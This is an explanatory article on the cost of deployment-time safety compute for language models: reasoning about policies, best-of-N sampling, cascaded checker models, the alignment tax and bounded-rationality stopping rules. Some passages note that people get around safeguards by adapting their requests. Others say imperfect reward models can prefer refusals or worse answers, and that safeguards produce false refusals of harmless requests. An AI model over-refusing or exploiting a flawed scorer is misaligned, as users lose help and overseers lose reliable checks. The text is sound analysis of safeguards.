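# How much computation to spend on keeping a deployed AI system aligned

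## What is deployment-time compute for alignment, and what does it buy?

Deployment-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while serving requests, as opposed to the computation its developer used to train it. Most of it goes into producing answers, but some can go into alignment steering, which moves the model's outputs towards intended and safe behaviour without changing the model itself. The system's operator can choose how much compute to use for steering on each request, and has to pay for it each time.

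### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jin (2026) explains in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, that an answer of n tokens takes n steps, and that extra hardware cannot run them in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before. Jin also notes that memory use grows with the length of the text, because the machine keeps intermediate results for every token it has handled.

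Each step takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter, a parameter being one of the numbers that training sets. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, and about 42 trillion for an answer of 300 tokens. Arithmetic is only part of it, because the chip must also read the parameters out of memory. For the simplest case, one chip serving short requests, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as

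$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes up, B the speed at which the chip reads memory, C the operations it performs per second, and b the number of requests it serves together. The left-hand term is reading time and the right-hand term is arithmetic. Only the arithmetic grows with b, so a single reading of the parameters can serve many users, and the cost per token falls as the batch grows until the two terms are equal. Beyond that point users wait longer and nobody saves anything.

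An operator who wants more speed can split the model across several chips, but the chips lose time exchanging results. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, running at the highest attainable speed costs about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. Developers also charge more for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half the standard rate and a fast mode at twice that rate.

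During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters over a very large body of data, pays for that once per model, and then leaves them fixed while the model serves the public. Deployment costs continue for as long as the model is in use. Erdil estimates that the cumulative cost of serving models is about the same as the initial training cost, and in some cases higher. Jin cites an estimate that serving takes roughly two-thirds of all AI compute, though the share varies by company. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving, so serving was 40% of the combined total. Good behaviour learned in training adds little or nothing to the cost of each answer, while a safety check made at deployment adds to the cost of every answer it covers.

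### Three ways to spend it on safety

Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot what dose of a common painkiller becomes dangerous for a small adult. The person asking might be a parent who has just found an open packet, a nurse, or someone thinking about suicide. Refusing to answer would fail the parent, but giving only a number might harm the person in crisis. A good answer probably gives the limit printed on the label, explains that exceeding it is an emergency even without symptoms, and says who to call.

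One way to get that answer more reliably is to have the model reason about the rules before it replies. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies so they can apply them to each request, a method it calls deliberative alignment. For the painkiller question, the model might generate several hundred tokens about who could be asking, what the policy allows and what help to include before it starts its reply. Customers never see this text through OpenAI's programming interface, but it takes up room in the model's working context, and customers pay for it, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model produces.

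The system can also search among candidate answers. For example, it might draw four replies to the same question, of which one refuses, one gives only the number, and two give the limit together with an emergency contact. A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, ranks the four, and the system returns the top one. This is called best-of-N, here with N equal to four. According to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), the operator can adapt such a system to a new purpose without retraining it, by changing what the reward model rewards. The paper adds that the method depends on the underlying model already producing good answers some of the time. Since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, it may score the refusal highest.

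Separate models can also check what goes in and what comes out. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a judgement with its reasoning. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier to find content on the subject, then passes only that content to a slower reasoning model. This arrangement is called a cascade. The small classifier would very likely flag the painkiller question, and the reasoning model would then decide whether to allow the drafted reply. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a biology or cybersecurity query to Fable 5.2, they often send it to a less capable model instead of blocking it.

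An operator can combine these methods, and OpenAI combines the reasoning with the checks. They fail in different places. Reasoning depends on the judgement of the model that writes the answer, whereas a separate checker can catch a mistake that the answering model missed, unless it has the same blind spot.

### Tokens, seconds, dollars and overhead

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its large model. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs exactly a hundredth as much. This example assumes that the painkiller question and the chatbot's instructions total 200 tokens, the answer is 300 tokens, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. The plain answer then costs 1.7 cents on Astra. The table shows what each safety measure would add, using illustrative token counts.

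| Measure | Extra tokens | Extra cost | Effect on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens of reasoning about the rules | 500 out | 2.5 cents | 5 seconds before the first word |
| Four candidates instead of one | 600 in, 900 out | 5.1 cents, plus scoring | all four run at once, but the user sees nothing for 3 seconds |
| A check by Luna | 2,000 in, 200 out | 0.03 cents | about 2 seconds, if the answer waits for the verdict |
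| The same check by Astra | 2,000 in, 200 out | 3 cents | about 2 seconds, if the answer waits for the verdict |

Reasoning can run far longer than this. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of 3,000 hidden tokens before a 300-token answer. The hidden tokens are charged at the output rate, so the output bill is eleven times what the visible answer alone would cost. Prices are only a rough guide to what the operator itself pays, because they include the seller's margin.

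Overhead is the compute used for safety as a percentage of some base, and the figure is meaningless unless the base is stated. For the check in the table, the overhead is about 1.8% of the cost of the answer when Luna checks an answer from Astra, and about 176% when Astra does the checking. If Luna writes the answer and Astra checks it, the same 3 cents is more than 17,000% of the cost of the answer. The overhead also depends on how much traffic is checked. If Astra checks one in a hundred of its own answers, the checks cost 176% as much as the answers they cover, but under 2% as much as all answers if the answers cost about the same. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, 16% of the total is an overhead of 19% on everything else.

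### What the money buys

Measuring the result takes two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, for a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because if a single try succeeds 1% of the time, someone who makes a hundred independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. It matters because a checker that blocked everything would bring the attack success rate to zero but would be useless. Extra compute has therefore helped if attacks succeed less often with no rise in false refusals, or if false refusals fall with no rise in successful attacks. Anthropic announced the second kind of improvement when it updated the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5 to produce substantially fewer false positives.

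The safety margin is the gap between a deployed system's measured risk and the highest risk that its operator or regulator accepts. Suppose the operator of the medical chatbot accepts up to ten harmful answers per million borderline questions, and testers find four in a million trials. The margin is six per million. If the operator switches to a checker that uses less compute and the count rises to eight, the system still passes, but the margin shrinks to two per million.

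The original margin of six was also less secure than it looked. Four failures in a million trials are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about nine per million, so a cautious operator would treat the margin as one.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the term "safety margin". The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The safety chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only the most advanced models. Measure 4.1 requires developers who sign the Code to include a safety margin when they decide whether each large-scale risk from a model is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three kinds of error: the model may become more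 capable after the assessment, the tests may not have revealed everything it can do, and people may get around the safeguards or switch them off. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report the details to the EU's AI Office.

The Code sets no number, and developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code's margin is an allowance for what the assessors may have got wrong, which is slightly different from the gap in the chatbot example. A system is acceptable when the measured gap is at least as large as that allowance. The chatbot's gap of six is just about enough, since statistical uncertainty alone requires an allowance of five.

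The Code's recitals call for developers to consider the computing resources available when the model runs, partly because these affect how well safeguards work. But Measure 7.6 lists an increase in inference compute, another name for deployment-time compute, among the changes that can undermine an earlier finding of acceptable risk. More computation can make a model better at harmful tasks as well as at following the rules, so it matters what the computation is used for.

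### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra burden of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides it into lost performance, the cost of developing the safer model, and delay before release. He proposes measuring lost performance in compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at deployment to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. An aligned model that must generate two answers instead of one to match that performance therefore has a tax of 100%, not counting the compute used to score the answers.

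In his next example, he counts drawing four answers on a tenth of all tasks as a 40% tax, but that figure includes the one answer each of those tasks would have needed anyway. Those tasks now use 0.4 times the original total compute and the rest use 0.9, for a total of 1.3, so the tax is 30%.

Leike thought that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who buy access to a model can easily switch suppliers. He thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable where the system does not compete for customers, as when AI models carry out alignment research. The 10% was a guess, and OpenAI's later figure of up to 16% suggests that a leading company can bear more, at least for a while. The comparison is loose, because Leike had in mind a price disadvantage against rivals, and a cost that all rivals share does not create one. The tax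 can also be negative. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without such training.

According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax: getting developers to pay it and making it smaller. With deployment-time compute, this choice keeps recurring, because the operator can change the amount at any time and save money on every request by reducing it. How much computation should an operator spend on the painkiller question, if each further token costs as much as the last and probably helps less? What is lost when a tight budget cuts the reasoning, search or checking short? When developers compete on price, do their safety margins shrink predictably?

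## How does bounded rationality say a system should decide how long to compute?

Bounded rationality is the study of good decisions by people or machines that lack the time or computing power to find the best one. Under classical decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory ignores the time and computation needed to find that action. When these matter, the agent must also decide how long to compute before it acts. An operator who sets a token budget for the painkiller question is deciding this for the system.

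### Good enough, and the price of doing better

The modern study of bounded rationality begins with the economist Herbert Simon. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. The seller takes the first offer that is high enough instead of comparing every possible buyer. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers tend to come one at a time, and a seller who turns down $16,000 may never get a better one. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level, and in 1956 he named the strategy satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 article.

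A chatbot can satisfice by drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. Deciding when to stop this way takes little computation because the system doesn't have to estimate what a longer search would find, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), credit Simon's work with describing how real decision-makers behave but complain that it never produced a general method for designing better ones.

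In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess player with a fixed time for each move meets this standard by examining whichever lines of play lead to the best choice before time runs out. By the same standard, the right aspiration level is the one that gives the best result after accounting for the effort of searching.

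Applying Good's standard requires knowing how the benefit of thinking changes over time. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) works through a case from intensive care. A patient's breathing is changing quickly, and a computer must estimate the probability of a certain condition before it decides on a costly treatment. The estimate grows more precise with computing time, but the patient is getting worse. Horvitz therefore multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises to a peak and then declines. The computer should act at the peak, even though more time would improve the estimate.

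Horvitz then compares two methods. Random simulation starts slowly but ends up more precise, while a simplified model that leaves out the less important connections gives a rough answer sooner. Simulation is the better choice at first, but if the patient's oxygen suddenly drops, delay becomes more harmful and the simplified model is better. Under severe time pressure, a stored default may be more useful than anything the computer could compute. For the medical chatbot, this default would be a prepared message with an emergency number.

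### Answers that improve with time

Horvitz wanted methods that give gradually worse results as time runs short, instead of failing altogether. In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy called such methods anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and still return an answer, and the answer's expected quality rises with running time. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) recommends them for problems where computing the best answer is impossible in practice or not worth the money.

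A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computation. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures. The first takes two seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If the system runs them in that order, its profile rises in steps. It is zero for the first two seconds, 0.2 until the seventh second, 0.5 until the fourteenth, and 0.7 after that.

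The best plan depends on what the system knows about its deadline. If it knows it has exactly ten seconds, it should run only the seven-second procedure and get 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the same plan averages 0.21, because the deadline usually comes before the system has anything to return. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one averages 0.25, and no other plan does better.

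Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes while letters arrive at irregular intervals. They assumed a neural network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), so each extra second removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. At six letters a minute, the rate at which the machine did best, a well-chosen sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

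In these models the profile never falls, because the system always returns the best result it has completed. This requires the system to identify its best result correctly. A system that picks answers with an imperfect reward model may replace a good answer with a worse one that scores higher, so more computation can do harm.

### When the system must know its time limit in advance

Best-of-N is close to an interruptible algorithm, since the system can stop drawing answers at any moment and return the top-scoring one so far. Other methods are contract algorithms, which must know their time limit before they start and may have nothing to return if stopped early. A model that plans its reasoning around a budget of 2,000 tokens resembles a contract algorithm, because after 1,000 tokens it may not have begun its reply. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins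 and colleagues, 2002) notes that interruptible algorithms have more uses, but contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

There is a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs it with a limit of one second, then again with two, four, eight and so on, and always keeps the result of the longest completed run. These runs end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst moment to be interrupted is just before a run ends. At just under 15 seconds the longest completed run is the four-second one, whereas a system that had known the deadline could have used all 15 seconds on a single run. The ratio is 3.75. In general, if the last completed run had length 2^j, the next one would end at time 2^(j+2) − 1, so the worst ratio is

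$$\frac{2^{j+2}-1}{2^{j}} = 4-\frac{1}{2^{j}} < 4$$

The interrupted system therefore does at least as well as a system that knew its deadline but had a quarter of the time. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed this schedule in 1991, and Zilberstein and two colleagues later proved that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a larger fraction than a quarter.

More processors reduce the ratio. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with m processors the lowest possible ratio is (m+1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.5 for eight. The user waits less, but the operator pays for every processor. With two processors, the total computation in the worst case is 5.2 times the length of the longest completed run, and with eight it is almost 12 times.

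The guarantee assumes that each run starts from scratch and that a longer run never gives a worse result. A language model that could reuse its earlier reasoning might beat the factor of four. If longer reasoning sometimes made the model's answers worse, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### What the next step of computation is worth

Russell and Eric Wefald, in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, treated computations as actions that an agent should choose by their expected utility. Choosing computations this way is called metareasoning. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, explain that it is connected with the economics of information because a computation, like a measurement, changes what the agent knows and so may improve what it does.

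The value of computation is the expected gain from computing further before acting, minus the cost of doing so. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, give a formula that in simplified notation reads

$$\text{value of computation} = \sum_x P(x \mid r)\,u(x) - u(x_0) - \text{cost}(r)$$

where x₀ is the answer the system already has, r is the extra computation, and x runs over the answers it might have afterwards. The function u gives the utility of acting on each answer.

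Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's draft replies are harmful, each harmful reply costs $1,000, and a three-cent check catches 60% of the harmful replies without blocking any harmless ones. The check prevents an expected $6 of harm per draft, so its net value is $5.97. If the software sends the draft regardless of the result, the check prevents no harm and its net value is minus three cents.

The system can revise such estimates as it works. Horvitz and Klein studied a program that tests a logical claim by searching for a counterexample. Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the search would by now have found a counterexample to 90% of false claims. If it has found none, the chance that the claim is true rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The program can then use that probability to decide whether to keep searching or act. A safety checker could treat an unsuccessful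 search for faults in the same way, provided its designers knew how quickly it usually finds them.

Protos, an earlier system for urgent medical decisions, monitored the net value of further computation and acted once that value was no longer positive. Researchers usually reduce the computation needed to estimate this value by looking only one step ahead. This works when each step helps less than the one before, but it makes the system stop too soon when the first step achieves nothing by itself. For example, a model might spend its first 200 tokens restating the request before considering the policy.

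### Why bounded optimality judges whole programs

Russell and Subramanian object that the standard of type II rationality asks for something no machine can do. For each decision, the machine must find the best possible sequence of computations, and finding it may take more work than the original decision. They propose a different standard, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment:

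$$V(b, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every program } l \text{ that } M \text{ can run}$$

Here b is the bounded-optimal program, M is the machine, and **E** is a set of possible environments, each with a probability. V is the expected value, by the designer's chosen measure, of what happens when M runs program l.

The formula for perfect rationality is almost the same, but it compares every conceivable way of responding to events, including ways that no program could compute in time. Bounded optimality compares only programs that the machine can run. It needs no separate penalty for delay, because V measures results in the world. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but runs out of time loses the game, which lowers its V.

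Judging whole programs can also favor a cheap rule that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an operator passes only flagged messages to a large model, and some dangerous messages get through that a more careful sorting rule would have caught. If the careful rule costs a tenth of a cent more per message and prevents $400 of harm in a million messages, it costs $1,000 to save $400. The cheap rule is then the better program, even though it made the worse decision on each message it missed. Russell and Subramanian add that designers control programs, and that individual decisions follow from them. Judging programs and judging individual decisions are equivalent only for a program built to make a single decision in a single situation.

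They could construct provably bounded-optimal programs only for simple systems like the mail sorter, which run fixed procedures one after another. Some program must be the best for any given machine, but with larger sets of programs it is usually impossible to identify. They therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every environment complexity n above n₀,

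$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V* is the worst result in any environment of complexity n. In other words, the program would match any rival if it had a machine faster by some fixed factor.

The doubling schedule produces programs that meet this standard under many kinds of time pressure at once. With the three procedures above, such a program is built for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. It runs nothing for the first deadline, the two-second procedure for the second and third, and the seven-second procedure for the fourth. On a machine four times as fast, its profile is always at least as high as that of the best sequence for an unpredictable ten-second deadline. An operator would have to pay for that extra speed, although theorists can ignore a constant factor of four.

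### A stopping rule for safety compute

A simple model turns the theory into a token budget. Suppose that a request would lead to harm with probability p if the system spent nothing on safety, and that t units of compute reduce this to p·e^(−kt). The constant k describes how quickly computation removes risk. If harm costs H and each unit of compute costs c, the expected total cost is

$$C(t) = pH e^{-kt} + ct$$

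The first term falls with t and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-kpH e^{-kt} + c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kpH}{c}$$

This is a minimum because the second derivative is positive. At that point the next unit of compute prevents as much expected harm as it costs, so the value of computation is zero. If kpH is no greater than c, even the first unit prevents no more expected harm than it costs, so the best t is zero. Otherwise, substituting t* into p·e^(−kt) gives a harm probability of c/(kH).

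If p = 0.01, H = $1,000, k = 1 per thousand tokens and c = $0.01 per thousand tokens, each thousand tokens removes 63% of the remaining risk. The ratio kpH/c is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is 6.9, so the best budget is about 6,900 tokens. This budget costs 6.9 cents and lowers the risk to 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is then one cent, compared with $10 if the operator spends nothing.

The remaining risk, c/(kH), does not depend on p. Riskier requests get more computation until they are as safe as the others, and requests that start below 1 in 100,000 get none.

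The table shows what happens when the price of compute doubles.

| Operator's choice | Tokens | Harmful answers per million | Compute cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best budget at the original price | 6,900 | 10 | 6.9 cents | 1.0 cent | 7.9 cents |
| Price doubles, operator finds the new best budget | 6,200 | 20 | 12.4 cents | 2.0 cents | 14.4 cents |
| Price doubles, operator keeps the old token budget | 6,900 | 10 | 13.8 cents | 1.0 cent | 14.8 cents |
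| Price doubles, operator keeps spending constant | 3,450 | 316 | 6.9 cents | 31.6 cents | 38.5 cents |

The best response to the higher price is to cut the token budget by only 10%, but that doubles the number of harmful answers. Keeping the old budget avoids this increase and costs less than half a cent more per request. Holding spending constant requires halving the tokens, which makes harmful answers more than 30 times as common.

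The cheapest budget may still be too risky. The painkiller chatbot's operator accepted at most ten harmful answers per million borderline questions, so the original best budget would leave no safety margin, and the new one would break the limit. Reaching five per million takes about 7,600 tokens at either price. At the original price, that costs 0.7 cents more than the best budget. A fixed risk limit works like Simon's aspiration level, because the operator computes until the answer is safe enough, whatever the compute costs.

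### Where the theory runs into trouble

Deciding how long to compute also takes computation, and a system could go on to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Horvitz concluded that designers have to stop this regress with limits based on experience or rules of thumb. An operator can also do much of this computation in advance, for example by storing budgets for common types of request. The logarithm in the stopping rule takes almost no computation, but estimating p for a new request requires running a model on it.

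Dividing limited computing time among several tasks can be hard even with perfect information. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much it would save for each hour of planning in each city. With five hours, it does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5. With six hours, it does best to spend all of them on the third city, saving 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because savings in the third city stay flat for many hours of planning before they rise.

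Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Deciding which of several options to evaluate next is also hard in general, although a special case economists call Pandora's box has a simple solution. Choosing tests to determine the state of the world can be harder still.

These results are probably less serious for token budgets than they seem. If every profile has diminishing returns from the start, as in the stopping rule, the allocation problem is easy because the operator can put each unit where it helps most. If some profiles don't, the operator can still simplify the problem by allowing only a few budget levels. Dividing 5,000 units among a thousand requests with ten levels each takes roughly 50 million steps with a standard table-filling method, which is negligible compared with the trillions of operations a large model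 needs for a single answer. This assumes that all the requests are waiting at once and that the operator already has a profile for each.

Getting the profiles is harder. Russell and Subramanian prove that small errors in learned procedures and in estimates of their quality cause only a small loss overall. If each procedure is within 0.01 of the best available one and each estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, the loss is at most 0.05, with high probability. The proof assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this is too restrictive. People trying to get around a safeguard change their requests when they learn what it blocks, so a profile built from past traffic may not describe later attacks.

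Rare failures are also expensive to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials with no harmful answers. At 6.9 cents per trial, the safety compute alone costs about $20,700, and that tests only one point on one profile. If k is 0.5 rather than 1, spending 6,900 tokens leaves 316 harmful answers per million instead of ten.

If the safeguard has a blind spot, so that one request in a thousand leads to harm however long the system computes, the best budget barely changes, from 6,900 tokens to 6,800, but the remaining risk is about 100 times as high. An operator who doesn't know about the blind spot can therefore choose nearly the right budget and still badly underestimate the risk.

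H is often the least certain number. A death or a large-scale attack is hard to put a price on, and the operator who sets the budget may not be the one who bears the harm. Horvitz and Klein suggest averaging over the possible values when a utility is uncertain, but rare extremes can dominate the average. If harm costs $1,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10 million in the remaining one, the average is about $11,000, of which $10,000 comes from the extreme case.

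In the stopping-rule model, overestimating H is much safer than underestimating it. If H is really $1 million and the operator assumes $1,000, the expected total cost per request is $10.07 instead of the minimum of 15 cents. If H is really $1,000 and the operator assumes $1 million, the cost is about 14 cents instead of 8. Because the best budget grows with the logarithm of H, assuming a thousand times more harm only doubles the number of tokens. This favours generous budgets for severe harms, as long as extra computation keeps reducing the risk.

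### Do language models already ration their own thinking?

Training can reward a language model for correct answers without penalizing it for using more tokens. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether models adapt their effort to a task's difficulty even so. Each problem gave 3 to 16 variables and a set of trial results, and the model had to find the pair of variables that determined the outcome. It could check each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate pairs that did not fit. Elimination works quickly for simple rules such as "both must be on", but helps much less for "exactly one must be on", because each trial rules out fewer pairs.

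On 3,000 such problems, models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family tended to check every pair when there were few variables and turned to elimination as the number grew. They used elimination less for "exactly one" rules, and the Qwen models hardly used it there at all. The models' reasoning also grew longer as problems got bigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rational use of limited resources emerges without an explicit penalty for computation.

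The experiment shows only that the models changed method and wrote more when problems were harder. A rational system should also stop when the benefit of further computation no longer justifies the resources it uses, but the experiment did not penalize the models for using tokens. Problem size and number of trials predicted the choice of method poorly, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.16 in the best statistical model. Another language model classified the methods, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time in a check of 100 responses. The tasks were logic puzzles, so the results do not show whether a model spends more effort when a mistake would be dangerous.

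Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, applies the older theory to speech and other input that arrives gradually. A system can start computing early, using information that may be incomplete, or wait for more input and have less time to compute.

In Zhang's example, four blocks of evidence arrive over four seconds and the answer is due half a second later. If the question comes first, the system can keep a running count of exactly what it needs, which takes little processing. If the question comes last, that count starts too late, and the system does better to build a general index as the evidence arrives. The index takes 3.25 seconds of processing. If only 2.75 seconds are available, the system cannot finish the index and must guess the question in advance. If 60% of its guesses are right, it gives a correct answer on time 60% of the time.

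These figures are illustrative, and Zhang proposes experiments but does not report any. The idea applies to safety checks on live conversations. A checker that starts before the user has finished speaking can reply sooner, but a final clause may make a harmless request dangerous. Zhang therefore includes the effort of correcting outdated work in the decision to start early.

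## How much safety does each extra sample buy?

In best-of-N, an operator generates N complete answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The answers usually differ because the serving software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each painkiller answer from GPT-6 Astra costs 1.7 cents, so four cost 6.8 cents, 16 cost 27 cents and 256 cost $4.35, plus the cost of scoring.

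Suppose the scorer always ranks good answers above bad ones. The system then returns a bad answer only if all N samples are bad. If each sample is independently bad with probability p, this happens with probability p^N. When p is 10%, the failure rate is 10% with one sample, 1% with two and 0.01% with four.

This is the same exponential decline as in the stopping rule, with k equal to ln(1/p) for each extra answer. If a bad answer does $1,000 of harm, the operator should draw five answers. The fifth draw costs 1.7 cents and prevents 9 cents of expected harm, but a sixth would prevent only 0.9 cents, so its value of computation is negative.

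The calculation applies to one request at a time, so using the average failure rate across requests can understate how many failures remain. If one request in ten always gets a bad answer and the others never do, the average is still 10%, but extra draws don't help. If p is spread evenly between zero and 20%, four draws leave 3.2 failures in 10,000, about three times the 1 in 10,000 calculated from the average.

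### The cost of departing from default behaviour

Best-of-N fits a branch of bounded rationality that measures computation by how much it changes an agent's behaviour. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts with an agent with a default probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(x). For a language model, p₀ is the probability of each answer in a single ordinary sample.

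The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the size of the change. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, define it as

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it grows as the agent shifts towards options it rarely chose by default. If a model gives a good answer half the time and deliberation makes a good answer certain, the divergence is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If only 1 in 100 answers was good before deliberation, it is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats.

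Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The amount needed depends only on probability, less probable results need more, and the amounts for successive steps add up. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, only a logarithm turns them into amounts that add. They compare this to using a piston to push a gas molecule into a smaller part of a box, which takes work proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the volumes.

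The agent then maximises expected utility minus the cost of changing its behaviour:

$$\max_p \left[\sum_x p(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\right]$$

The number β sets the weight of utility relative to information, so a high β means that deliberation carries only a small penalty. Gottwald and Braun derive the same formula by starting with an agent that has a fixed limit on its divergence. In their version, 1/β is the penalty per unit of divergence that keeps the agent within the limit.

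To solve the problem, add a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}$$

Z, the sum of p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) over all options, makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent multiplies each option's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the option's usefulness. When β is zero, the agent keeps its default behaviour. As β grows without limit, its probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

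Suppose the medical chatbot gives a bare number 25% of the time, refuses 25% of the time, and gives the limit with an emergency contact the other 50%. The utilities of these answers are 0, 0.2 and 1. With β equal to 3, the probability of the full answer rises from 50% to 93%, and the probability of the bare number falls from 25% to 2%.

### Turning β into a number of draws

An agent can follow this formula without listing every option. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses rejection sampling. The agent draws an option x from its default distribution p₀ and accepts it with probability e^(β(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting x is proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)), as the formula requires. This is a form of satisficing in which chance partly decides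 whether an option is good enough.

Each draw passes with probability Z/e^(βU\*), so the expected number of draws is

$$E[\text{draws}] = \frac{e^{\beta U^*}}{Z}$$

For the chatbot with β equal to 3, the expected number of draws is 1.9. It rises only to two as β grows without limit, because half of the model's ordinary answers are already the best kind. If only one answer in a hundred were that good, the expected number would approach 100, and being 99% sure of finding one would take 459 draws. The number of draws needed at deployment therefore depends heavily on how often the trained model already gives good answers.

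Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among a million options, all equally likely by default, whose utilities follow the curve x² between zero and one. Picking at random gives an average utility of 0.33. By the formulas above, β = 10 takes about 19 draws and gives an average of 0.89. Raising β to 100 takes about 199 draws, roughly ten times as many, and raises the average by only 0.10, to 0.99.

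Other cases take far more draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the number can grow exponentially with β. If almost every answer is worthless, β = 10 can take up to e^10 draws, or about 22,000.

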